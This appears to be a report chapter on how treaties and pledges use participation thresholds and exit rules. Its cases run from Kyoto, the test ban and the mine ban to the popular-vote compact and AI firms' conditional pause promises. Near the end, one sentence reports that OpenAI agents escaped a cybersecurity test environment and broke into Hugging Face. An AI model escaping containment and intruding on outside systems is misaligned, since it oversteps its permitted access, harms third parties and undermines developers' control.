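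Russia used its position to win concessions. At talks in Marrakesh in late 2001, it nearly doubled the credit it could claim for managing its forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tons of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that Russia would speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. It ratified that November. Russia gave up little, because its target was its 1990 level of emissions and the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions far below that level.

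Russia's forest credits did more harm than a payment from other countries would have, because the credits allowed more emissions. Negotiators who need one more member may find it easier to weaken the obligation than to raise money.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol when its obligation became expensive. It had promised to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17 percent above it. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended.

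Under Kyoto's compliance rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period. But a country could avoid this penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for the next period. Canada's withdrawal closely fits Barrett's theory that an agreement must deter lawful exit as well as cheating. The countries that kept their first-period targets all met them, some by buying credits. This record is less impressive because the United States never joined, Canada left, and several former communist countries had targets they could meet without effort.

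The amendment that set new targets for Kyoto's second period, 2013 to 2020, needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties. It entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of that period. Many of the countries with targets had been following them voluntarily, while Japan, Russia and New Zealand had declined to take new ones. The threshold was based on how many parties had formally accepted the amendment, which had almost no connection with who was cutting emissions.

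The Paris Agreement took effect much faster, within eleven months of its adoption in December 2015, but it lets each country choose its own target. The United States has left twice, rejoining in between. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), no other party has used the exit clause, although many are widely thought to be breaking at least one requirement. For instance, national climate plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. A government has no need to leave an agreement it can breach without penalty, so counting members can miss a good deal of defection.

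### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list covers all the states then thought likely to test, so none of them would have to give up testing while another on the list remained free to test. The rule also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect. India objected to the rule and said before the treaty's adoption in 1996 that it would not sign.

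More than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot enter into force without nine others. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014) uses the treaty to illustrate the risk of setting a threshold too high.

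Nuclear testing nevertheless almost stopped after 1996. States carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and from then until the end of 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested, six times between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty only partly explains why testing stopped. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations ended. The United States and Russia had also learned so much from past tests that a new round would probably have helped newer nuclear powers more. For those two countries, the situation was closer to an assurance game, in which each player prefers not to test as long as the others don't.

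A 1992 US law banned US nuclear tests after September 1996, with a release clause that would end the ban if another state tested after that date. India's tests in 1998 met this condition, but the United States still did not test. A release clause only permits a member to stop restraining itself, and the United States had its own reasons to continue.

The treaty's ban doesn't bind anyone yet, but its signatories set up a preparatory organization that built most of a worldwide network of stations. These stations detect explosions through seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles. The network picked up all six North Korean tests, so a state considering a sizable secret test has to expect discovery.

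Members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot use its on-site inspections until all 44 required states ratify it, which makes defection harder to prove. The hardest disputes concern very small explosions. The United States has accused Russia of conducting tests that produced some nuclear yield, which Russia denies. Distant sensors may not settle the question, but inspectors at the site might.

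The long wait also weakens the legal duty of states that have signed or ratified. Before a treaty takes effect, they must normally refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. But UIA, which maintains an encyclopedia of world problems, points out that even states that have ratified can be freed from this duty. Under the Vienna Convention, the duty lasts only if entry into force is not unduly delayed, and after 30 years a state could reasonably argue that it has been.

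Restraint on nuclear testing has become less secure. In October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing for tests. If each state refrains only because the others do, an accusation that nobody can check could restart testing.

### Leaving the mine ban before a war

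The mine-ban convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, about 90 countries accepted the final text in September 1997. Any 40 states had to ratify the convention before it could take effect. The fortieth ratification came a year later, and the convention took effect in March 1999.

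The threshold was so open that the ban could start without the countries that mattered most to the supply of mines. More than 160 states had joined by August 2025, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan had not, according to *Ottawa Treaty* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The campaign's organizers had chosen speed and a clear norm over a treaty that the major powers could delay. This avoided the test ban's long wait, but the treaty's members had to give up mines while some of their potential enemies kept them.

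No member left the Mine Ban Treaty for a quarter of a century. Then, in 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made going without mines seem much riskier to them. They weren't responding to cheating by another member or to a fall in membership.

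The participation threshold could not help prevent the five departures. Even after them, the convention had about four times as many members as it had needed to start, and none of the five had been pivotal. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so a border with Russia doesn't fully explain why the others left.

The exit rule may have encouraged the five to leave when they did. The relevant article, reprinted in Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, requires a withdrawing member to give six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons. If the member is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends.

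This rule is meant to hold members to the ban when mines would be most useful to them. But it also gives a government that foresees a war a reason to leave early, because it must give notice at least six months before the war begins or fight without mines. The five states could leave because they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war and couldn't leave, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and other members objected that the convention doesn't allow this. An agreement to pause AI development that barred members from leaving during a crisis would likewise give them a reason to leave at the first sign of one.

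Pierini (2025) argues that national security is not a sufficient legal justification for withdrawing, and that such withdrawals undermine the principles of humanitarian law. The argument is hard to sustain as a limit on the right to leave, because under the convention withdrawal is an exercise of national sovereignty. A member must explain its reasons, but nobody has the power to reject them.

The remaining members did little to penalize the five for leaving. They met in Geneva in June 2025, for the first time since the five had announced their plans. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that campaigns for the ban, complains in *No to the return of antipersonnel landmines* that the members failed to defend the treaty. But the convention gave them few ways to respond, since it has no trade measures or deposits. Most of the five also belong to NATO and the EU alongside their critics, who did not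 want to punish them while Russia was at war nearby.

### Clauses that release the members

None of these four treaties frees its members automatically when an outsider becomes dangerous. Two older treaties addressed that problem. The Hague Convention of 1907 set rules for land warfare, including the treatment of prisoners and occupied territory, but they applied between members "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Lawyers call this a general participation clause. It was both a participation trigger in each new war and a release clause, because a single belligerent that had not joined could free all the others from the rules, even in their dealings with one another.

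Governments included the clause because an army that spares a town or feeds its prisoners may be at a disadvantage against one that does not, and its allies may suffer too. But the clause applied regardless of a belligerent's size. When the First World War broke out, Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified the 1907 convention, so in strict law it did not apply to Germany, France or Britain either.

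In practice the gap was smaller, because all the original belligerents had joined a very similar convention in 1899. That convention had the same kind of clause, but no outsider triggered it at the start of the war. Governments also kept accusing each other of breaking the Hague rules, and seldom argued in their defense that the rules had lapsed.

The best-known breach came before the release clause took effect. In an 1899 declaration, members promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. The promise would lapse if a non-member entered the war, as the United States did in April 1917, but by then German troops had been using gas for two years. Germany's defenders argued that the attack at Ypres in April 1915 was lawful because the chlorine came from cylinders instead of projectiles. With this narrow reading of the obligation, Germany did not need the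 release clause to justify its defection.

After the Second World War, defendants at Nuremberg argued that the 1907 Hague convention had not applied because several belligerents were not members. The tribunal found it unnecessary to decide this, because it held that by 1939 all civilized nations accepted the convention's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Governments had already dropped the requirement that all belligerents be members for prisoners of war. The Geneva convention of 1929 kept members bound to one another even if a non-member joined the fighting.

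The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 allowed a more gradual release. Its main members, Britain, the United States and France, agreed to limit the size of their warships and guns, with battleship guns capped at 14 inches. Because Japan had walked out of the negotiations, they also agreed that this cap would rise to 16 inches if any member of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose.

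The treaty also had a clause later called the escalator clause. If an outsider built ships beyond the limits, each member could, after notifying and consulting the others, exceed them only as far as it judged necessary for its security. The rest of the treaty would stay in force, so the clause worked much like the partial penalty in the five-party example.

Early in 1938, the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit in the Second London Naval Treaty. Japan refused to answer. The three governments invoked the treaty's escalator clause and in June raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact secretly building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. The three governments had acted without proof that Japan was exceeding the limit. Waiting for proof would have lost them years of construction time.

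Some members could make more use of the release than others. Britain needed new battleships quickly and had designed them around 14-inch guns, which it kept after the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States had left itself time to switch to the larger guns. A release from an AI pause could also favor some companies over others, if only some had kept their staff and chips ready for the forbidden work.

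The escalator clause kept the treaty in force until war broke out in 1939 and the members suspended it. But the new limit allowed almost every battleship the members wanted to build, which is partly why they kept to it. The clause did prevent a sudden collapse. With a general participation clause instead, Japan's refusal would have freed the three governments from every limit on one another in 1936.

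### How negotiators choose a threshold

These cases don't show how well thresholds work in general, because states set thresholds with some idea of who will join. When about 90 governments have already accepted a text, as with the mine ban, a threshold of 40 is nearly certain to be met. The treaty might have gained the same members just as quickly if it had bound each state as soon as that state ratified. A researcher comparing treaties by their thresholds could easily mistake support that already existed for an effect of the threshold.

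The bias can also work against high thresholds. In an undergraduate paper, Diallo coded 74 treaties and counted a threshold as high only if it required particular states or groups, such as large economies. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had a high threshold. Diallo argues that states set demanding thresholds where free riding is the greater danger, and that they want human rights treaties to take effect soon and spread norms. If this is right, the most demanding thresholds belong to treaties that would be hard to start and keep under any rule, so a simple comparison would make high thresholds look worse than they are.

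The paper codes a treaty that needs 100 ratifications from any states as low, and one that needs ratification by three particular neighbors as high. It therefore shows where negotiators insist on certain members, but not whether requiring more members helps.

In research for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cited by Diallo, Rebecca Johnson found that officials often look at the threshold when they debate whether a treaty is worth joining. If it is high, they know that important rivals will share the burden. A government that dislikes the treaty can also see from the threshold how easily it could stay unbound. It can support a threshold that requires the participation of a state certain to refuse, then sign the treaty and receive some credit for a promise it doesn't expect to have to keep.

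The evidence leaves out failed negotiations, because governments that can't agree on a threshold may never produce a treaty for researchers to count. A fairer test would be to follow the same treaty over time and check whether states ratify faster as the threshold gets close, when each ratification is more likely to be pivotal. That would remove the differences between treaties, but it would still measure how states join. To study whether they stay, researchers need treaties whose members came under real pressure to leave. Few treaties with a demanding threshold meet that condition, partly because the test ban, the most demanding of the six, has never entered into force and so has no members who could leave.

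## The National Popular Vote compact and mass pledges

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement among US states that would change how they elect a president. Like the nuclear test ban, it has gone years without reaching the threshold it needs to take effect.

Americans elect their president through 538 electors. Each state appoints as many electors as it has members of Congress, the District of Columbia appoints three, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who won that state, though Maine and Nebraska choose some of theirs by congressional district. A candidate can therefore lose the national vote and still become president, as George W. Bush did in 2000 and Donald Trump did in 2016.

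### What the members promise

Under the compact, each member would appoint the electors of whichever candidate won the most votes nationwide, even if its own voters preferred someone else. The Maine Legislature's *Election of the President of the United States by Popular Vote*, Maine's enacted version of the compact, delays this duty until the members together hold a majority of the electors. From then on, the winner of the national vote would become president regardless of how the other states appointed theirs.

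National Popular Vote, the group that drafted the compact, says it needs a threshold because a state that acted alone would give voters elsewhere a say over its electors and get no say over theirs. A few states acting together could also end up helping only the other party. If only Democratic states joined and the promise started at once, a Republican who won the national vote would gain their electors, while a Democrat who won it would gain nothing, because those electors would already be Democratic. In an online discussion on December 31, 2000, Tony Anderson Solgard of Minneapolis suggested solving this by having the law start only when "X number of states" had adopted the same plan.

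The compact takes effect when its members first hold a majority of electors. But members must appoint electors for the national winner in a given election only if they also hold a majority on July 20 of that year. If they have lost their majority by then because a member left or a census moved electors to other states, the compact remains in force, but this duty lapses until members regain a majority.

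### Forty-eight electors short

By late November 2026, eighteen states and the District of Columbia, with a total of 222 electors, had joined the compact. Virginia joined most recently, in April, after Democrats won its governorship and full control of its legislature. No Republican-led state has joined. According to NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort*, a Pew survey found that eight in ten Democrats but only 46 percent of Republicans wanted a popular vote to replace the current system.

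In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won full control of Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which have 61 electors. NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that at least four of the five would have to join the compact. Not every group of four is enough. *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote* (Worcester, 2026) notes that the likeliest paths need Michigan, Pennsylvania and two of the other three.

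The table shows how much room each path would leave, and which members would be pivotal on July 20.

| States that join | Total electors | Pivotal members |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Pennsylvania, Nevada, Wisconsin | 272 | All of them |
| Michigan, Pennsylvania, Arizona, Nevada | 273 | All except Delaware, Vermont and the District of Columbia |
| Michigan, Pennsylvania, Arizona, Wisconsin | 277 | The 15 states with at least eight electors |
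| All five | 283 | California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Michigan, New Jersey |

A campaign consultant told The Center Square (*Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College*) that organizers were looking at states that could bring the total above 286, which would take at least one state beyond these five. Even a total above 286 would not protect the compact against the loss of a large member.

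The five states also have the most to lose by joining, because presidential candidates now focus on their voters and neglect most others. Daily Kos' *Nevada takes first key step toward joining pact to elect president* (2023) reports that Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed a bill to join in 2019 because he thought the state would lose influence. Nevada's governor-elect, also a Democrat, supports joining, and NPR reports that Pennsylvania's governor is open to it. Arizona's governor once supported the compact but has not commented recently.

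A new member's law must be in effect, not just passed, by July 20, 2028. In Michigan, a law takes effect 90 days after the end of the year's session unless two thirds of each chamber vote to start it sooner. Without that vote, a bill passed in 2028 would miss the deadline, so the state would have to pass it in 2027.

### When a member would want to break the promise

National Popular Vote uses the 2004 election to show what the compact might require. George W. Bush won the national vote by about three million, but 55 percent of California voters chose John Kerry. Under the compact, California would have appointed 55 Republican electors, which would not have changed the result because Bush won anyway. But if about 59,000 of Bush's Ohio voters had switched to Kerry, Kerry would have become president under the usual rules, and the compact would have required California to help elect Bush.

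The Cato Institute's *National Popular Vote Compact*, a critical commentary, asks what would happen if a state's leaders refused to honor the compact because they loathed the winner. The damage a refusal could do depends on the election. The table assumes that all five new states have joined, that elector counts are the same as today's, and that a state that refuses gives all its electors to the candidate who won that state.

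| Election | Result if every member complies | Refusals that would change the president |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2024, when Trump won both the national vote and the presidency | Trump 533, Harris 5 | None by members that Harris carried |
| As in 2016, when Clinton won the national vote but lost the presidency | Clinton 287, Trump 251 | Pennsylvania alone, or any two of Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin |
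| A Republican wins the national vote, but the Democrat carries every current member plus Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and New Hampshire | Republican 534, Democrat 4 | All 22 members that the Democrat carried, acting together |

In the third case, the Democrat would have won under the old rules with exactly 270 electors, the minimum needed. The member states that voted for the Democrat might be furious, but one state breaking its promise alone would not change the result. They would all have to defect, and even Delaware, with three electors, could stop the Democrat from winning by honoring the compact. The members could still coordinate a defection, and a governor might refuse to comply simply to please voters at home.

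The 2016 case is more dangerous because the presidency could depend on one closely divided state whose voters had chosen the loser of the national popular vote. Democrats will govern all five of the new states in 2028, so none of them would be likely to overturn a Democratic victory. But the compact would also apply to later elections, when party control may have changed. A Republican government in Pennsylvania could then decide the presidency by refusing to follow the compact once, and any loss of trust among the members would come after its candidate had won.

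The compact has no fine or deposit to offset a prize of that size, so its members would have to rely on courts to hold a state to its promise.

### The rule on leaving

A member state can leave by repealing its law, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after a president or vice president has qualified for the next term. This blackout normally runs from July 20 to January 20, which covers the party conventions, the election, the meeting of the electors and the count in Congress. National Popular Vote says the blackout prevents a state from leaving for partisan reasons during the campaign or after the vote.

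A legislature that wanted to leave would therefore have to act before it knew who had won. In most states, new laws take effect only after a delay unless a supermajority votes to waive it, so the legislature might have to decide months before July. Polls could still give a legislature a reason to leave. But the fixed dates avoid one problem with the mine-ban convention, whose members had to guess when a war might prevent them from withdrawing.

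It's unclear whether a court would enforce the blackout. National Popular Vote argues that a compact is a contract among states and overrides any conflicting state law, including one passed later. In 2023, in *New York v. New Jersey*, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed New Jersey to leave a harbor commission without New York's agreement. The harbor compact had no rule on withdrawal, so the Court had to supply one. The popular vote compact has an express rule, so the case supports leaving it less strongly.

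On the other side, the US Constitution gives each state's legislature the power to decide how the state appoints electors. In *McPherson v. Blacker* (1892), the Supreme Court quoted with approval a Senate report that said a legislature could take this power back at any time. A state that repealed its membership in September could argue that an earlier legislature had no right to sign the power away. It could add that Congress had approved the harbor compact but not this one.

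The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 closes part of the gap by requiring states to appoint electors under laws enacted before election day. A legislature that disliked the result could not lawfully change the rules afterward, regardless of how a court ruled on the blackout. For the 2028 election, the blackout would therefore matter most from July 20 to November 7. An official who refused to follow a valid law after the vote would present a different problem, which a court might have to settle within days.

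### Maine's attempt to leave

Maine joined in April 2024, when its governor let the bill become law without her signature. Opponents tried to force a referendum but failed to collect enough signatures. Trump then won the national vote in November, and in 2025 Republican legislators introduced a bill to withdraw. The bill's sponsor argued in *Testimony In Support of LD 252* (Bagshaw, 2025) that Maine's electors should reflect the will of Maine's voters.

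On May 20, 2025, the Maine House voted 76 to 71 to reject a committee minority's recommendation against a bill to withdraw the state from the compact. Three Democrats and two independents voted with the Republicans. The House then passed the bill without a roll call, according to The Maine Wire's *Maine House Votes to Withdraw from the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* (2025).

The Senate rejected the bill on June 16 by 18 votes to 16, with one senator excused (Maine State Senate, *Roll Call #567*, 2025). The next day, a motion to join the House in passing it failed 18 to 17 (Maine State Senate, *Roll Call #607*, 2025). Both chambers then insisted on their positions, which killed the bill (Davis, *Effort to pull Maine out of national popular vote compact fails*, 2025). If one senator had switched sides, the bill would have gone forward, although the governor could still have vetoed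 it.

Maine's legislators seem to have cared more about the principle, or about which party they expected the compact to benefit in future, than about the national vote going to a candidate the state had rejected in 2024. If the compact had been in force that year, Trump would have received all four of Maine's electors, including the three that Harris won. Yet Republicans mostly voted to leave the compact, while most Democrats voted to keep it.

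Membership can change easily because most members joined through an ordinary law, which a later majority can repeal. In 2020, Colorado's voters had the chance to cancel their state's membership and kept it by only 52 percent to 48. Joining by constitutional amendment would make membership harder to cancel, but it would also take longer.

Maine would have been the first state to withdraw from the compact, according to Maine Conservation Voters' *Staying in the National Popular Vote Compact* (2025). But the compact has never taken effect, so no state has yet had to appoint electors for a candidate its voters rejected.

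### Whether the compact is lawful

Opponents rely on the Constitution's Compact Clause, which bars states from making agreements with one another without the consent of Congress. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), however, the Supreme Court has generally required consent only for agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. Supporters reply that the compact adds nothing to the states' power, because the Constitution already lets them decide how to appoint their electors.

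In *Will 2028 Be Decided by the Popular Vote?*, Sheehan supports the compact but concedes that the Court may also consider whether an agreement harms states outside it. Under the compact, a non-member state's electors could no longer decide who became president, but its voters would count equally in the national total. Whether the state had suffered a legal harm would therefore depend on whether the Court considered the state itself or its people.

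If the Court required consent, the states would probably need an act of Congress, which the president could veto, as the Cato Institute observes. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

Worcester reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said on November 15 there was "no doubt" the Justice Department would take a challenge to the Supreme Court if necessary. Blanche expected a lower court to stop the compact first. PJ Media's *Here's How We Stop the Democrats' Scheme to Nuke the Electoral College* (2026) quotes him calling the compact a "blatant violation of the Constitution". Patrick Rosenstiel, a consultant to the campaign who describes himself as a conservative Republican, also expects a lawsuit, but he predicts that the states will win because courts have long recognized their broad power over electors.

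The timing of a ruling could matter almost as much as its content. If the Court struck down the compact in 2027, states would use the old rules in 2028. If it ruled between the election and the inauguration, it would in effect be choosing between two candidates. But judges may refuse to hear a case before the compact reaches its threshold, because it has no effect until then.

A court might also void one state's membership, perhaps because that state's constitution does not let voters in other states decide its electors. With 272 electoral votes in total, the compact would fall below 270 if it lost any member. If the court ruled in October that the membership had never been valid, the compact could turn out not to have met the threshold in July.

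### Adding up other states' votes

The compact counts votes from every state, including those that never joined. Each member's chief election official must add up the totals and treat any official count a state finishes by the federal deadline as conclusive. John Koza, who chairs National Popular Vote, told NPR that this needs no new bureaucracy, because every state already certifies its count. Relying on those counts also keeps members from throwing out votes they dislike.

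Critics worry about a close national result. The Cato Institute points out that the members could not compel other states to hold a recount. States also have different rules on who may vote, which could lead to claims that the combined total treats voters unequally. In a state where voters rank the candidates, officials would need to know whether to use the first-round totals or the totals after weaker candidates are eliminated. The compact does not create a body to settle such disputes. If all five new states joined, 24 officials would each add up the national vote, and nobody would have the authority to choose between conflicting totals.

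Members also have little time. Federal law requires governors to certify their electors at least six days before the electors meet. The compact gives members the same deadline to finish their own counts, and then another 24 hours to send those counts to one another. If a large state finished on the last day, some members might have to certify electors before they received its official statement.

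A state outside the compact could deliberately make the national popular vote harder to count. In 2021, North Dakota's Senate passed a bill that would have kept the state's vote totals secret until after the electors met, though it did not become law in that form. The compact's drafters anticipated that a state might stop holding a popular vote for president, in which case the member states would leave it out of the total. This would prevent one state from blocking the count, but it could also exclude millions of people from the national total.

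Akhil Reed Amar, a Yale law professor who helped originate the idea in 2001, now fears the lack of clear rules could lead to a constitutional crisis, according to the Cato Institute. He also expects a federal agency would have to produce the national vote total, and that Trump's appointees would run it. A disputed count would give a reluctant member state an excuse to break its promise without admitting it. Its governor could claim that another state had suppressed votes, and appoint the electors chosen by the governor's own voters.

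These legal arguments rest on a disagreement about what a presidential election is for. Supporters want every vote to count equally, and note that four in five Americans live in states that candidates can safely ignore. They also think a system that can elect the candidate with fewer votes is increasingly hard to defend. Opponents value separate state elections, and fear that a national vote would make politics more regional and favor large cities. A constitutional law professor at Willamette University told NPR that a change this large should be made by constitutional amendment, which could also create uniform voting rules. An amendment needs approval from three quarters of the states, so supporters see the compact as more practical.

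### Twenty thousand promises to move

The Free State Project relied only on its signers' word, whereas states' promises are backed by laws and courts. Jason Sorens proposed the project in 2001 to gather supporters of smaller government in one state with a small population, where they could influence its politics. Signers declared that they intended to move there within five years after 20,000 people had signed. Participants chose New Hampshire in 2003, and the project announced in February 2016 that it had reached its threshold.

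The five-year period for moving ended in early 2021. About 2,000 people had already moved by the time the project reached 20,000 signatures, and the commonly cited total for 2022 is a little over 6,000. Both numbers come from the project's own counts and should be treated as approximate. The total may also include people who moved without signing the pledge. Even if all 6,000 had signed, only about three in ten signers had kept their promise more than a year after the deadline.

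The condition looks even less effective if we exclude the early movers. They moved without waiting for 20,000 signatures, so they didn't need the assurance the threshold was meant to provide. Of the other 18,000 signers, about 4,000 moved, or 22 percent.

The long wait is probably part of the explanation. Someone who signed at 25 in 2002 was almost 40 when the five years began, and might have had a job and children in another state by then. Signing was free, and the project did not penalize people who stayed home. The threshold also counted signatures instead of people who had moved. Once it was met, a signer could see that most of the others had not yet moved, and was no surer than before that they would.

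The project succeeded by some measures. People who moved for it have won seats in New Hampshire's 400-member House of Representatives, and one of them, Jason Osborne, became its majority leader. A few thousand committed people may have been enough to achieve much of what the organizers wanted. But if the organizers had needed 20,000 people to move, they would have needed about 67,000 signatures, assuming three in ten signers moved.

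An organizer cannot know that rate in advance, and it may be very different for a promise that is easier to keep, such as the AI employees' proposed pledge to stop certain work. Organizers can estimate it better if they count only signers who have already committed money or effort. If the Free State Project had counted only people who had paid a deposit or found work in New Hampshire, it would have reached any given number more slowly, but the organizers would have had a better idea of how many people were coming.

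## What AI developers have promised on condition that rivals do the same

The Free State Project asked people to promise to act once enough others had promised too. Campaigners have asked the heads of AI companies for the same kind of promise. The executives have mostly replied with what they would like or expect to do if their rivals did the same.

### The demand for a conditional pause

The protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) called a march in San Francisco for March 21, 2026, with stops at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It demanded that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly commit to a "conditional global pause", in which each company would stop work on frontier models if all other laboratories worldwide credibly did the same. Independent auditors would check that the laboratories had stopped.

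This participation trigger has the highest possible threshold. Taken literally, any small laboratory could block the pause by refusing to join. For another march, on July 11, the organizers narrowed the condition so that only every other major AI company and China would have to stop. They expected about 200 people from 13 groups to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither version specified which companies count as major, how long the pause would last or who would announce that the others had stopped.

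The group had first made its request to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in September 2025. According to the group, Hassabis said early in 2026 that he would be open to the idea, but that international coordination was one of the main bottlenecks. The group reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. Amodei has also argued that he can't slow down while geopolitical adversaries build the same technology at a similar pace.

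Both men accepted the idea and gave a reason why the condition would not be met, but neither made the promise. Participation triggers are meant for this situation, because a party that signs gives up very little until the others have signed. An executive who would stop if everyone else did should therefore have little to lose by promising so in public. One honest reason to hesitate is that, with terms this vague, a company could face pressure to stop on thin evidence that laboratories in China had stopped too.

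### What Anthropic expects it would do

Anthropic came closest to such a promise in *When AI builds itself*, an essay published on June 4, 2026 about *recursive self-improvement*, the process of AI systems designing and building their own successors. The company committed to helping develop systems that would let developers verify that others had really stopped or slowed down. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

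The essay also states that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to agree to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check on the others. They would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, all of which the essay leaves open.

Anthropic's sentence is a prediction about the company's own conduct, so Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if it later decided not to pause. The organizers of the July march objected that a chief executive who expects to do something has not committed to doing it, and they seem to be right.

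Another problem is that the condition depends on what rivals do rather than what they sign. If each of five developers sincerely says it will stop once the other four have stopped, they will all wait for one another and none will stop. With a participation trigger, they would all stop when the fifth one signed. Anthropic seems to have a joint agreement in mind, since it writes about developers agreeing to stop under shared conditions, but it doesn't commit to signing one.

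The threshold also depends on what "near the frontier" means. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei later wrote that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A pause could probably start without any Chinese company if "near" meant within three months, but China's leading developers could each block it if "near" meant within a year. Anthropic's requirement that several countries take part suggests the wider definition.

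Anthropic says it wants these conditions because an immediate pause by one company would mainly change which company was in front. It adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

Some reports overstated the essay. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, covered the essay under a headline that had Anthropic urging a global pause.

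Amodei sounded less willing by November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes him to mean a pause without China, which would fit with the June essay. But only the first reason depends on who joins, and the other two would count against a pause even if every developer took part. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause with all the relevant parties. Rivals would learn from a clear answer whether Anthropic is waiting for them or has other objections.

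Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition concerns danger and doesn't depend on what rivals do, but he didn't say what evidence would convince him.

### Safety policies that loosen when rivals move ahead

Competition can also lead a company to drop a promise it has already made. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training any model that reached a set level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic had replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

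The 2026 revision widened an exception that had been in the policy since October 2024. The earlier version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written similar exceptions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier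 Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. It reasoned that these measures protect society only if all the relevant developers use them.

OpenAI's clause works like the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, which let members exceed a limit in response to an outsider without abandoning the whole agreement. It also requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival that caused the change. If several developers had this clause, however, they could all end up only slightly safer than the least careful company. Google DeepMind's clause is looser because it doesn't specify how many organizations must fall short, or by how much, before the company may change course.

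Each of these clauses lets a company relax its own policy because of a rival that never promised anything. The company takes on its obligations alone and may drop some of them later if the rival stays reckless. The public gets some protection in the meantime but can't count on it once the race becomes close.

### The letter from employees and executives

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused without any assurance that its rivals would do the same.

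Days later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter mentioned at the start. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the first 1,134 signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

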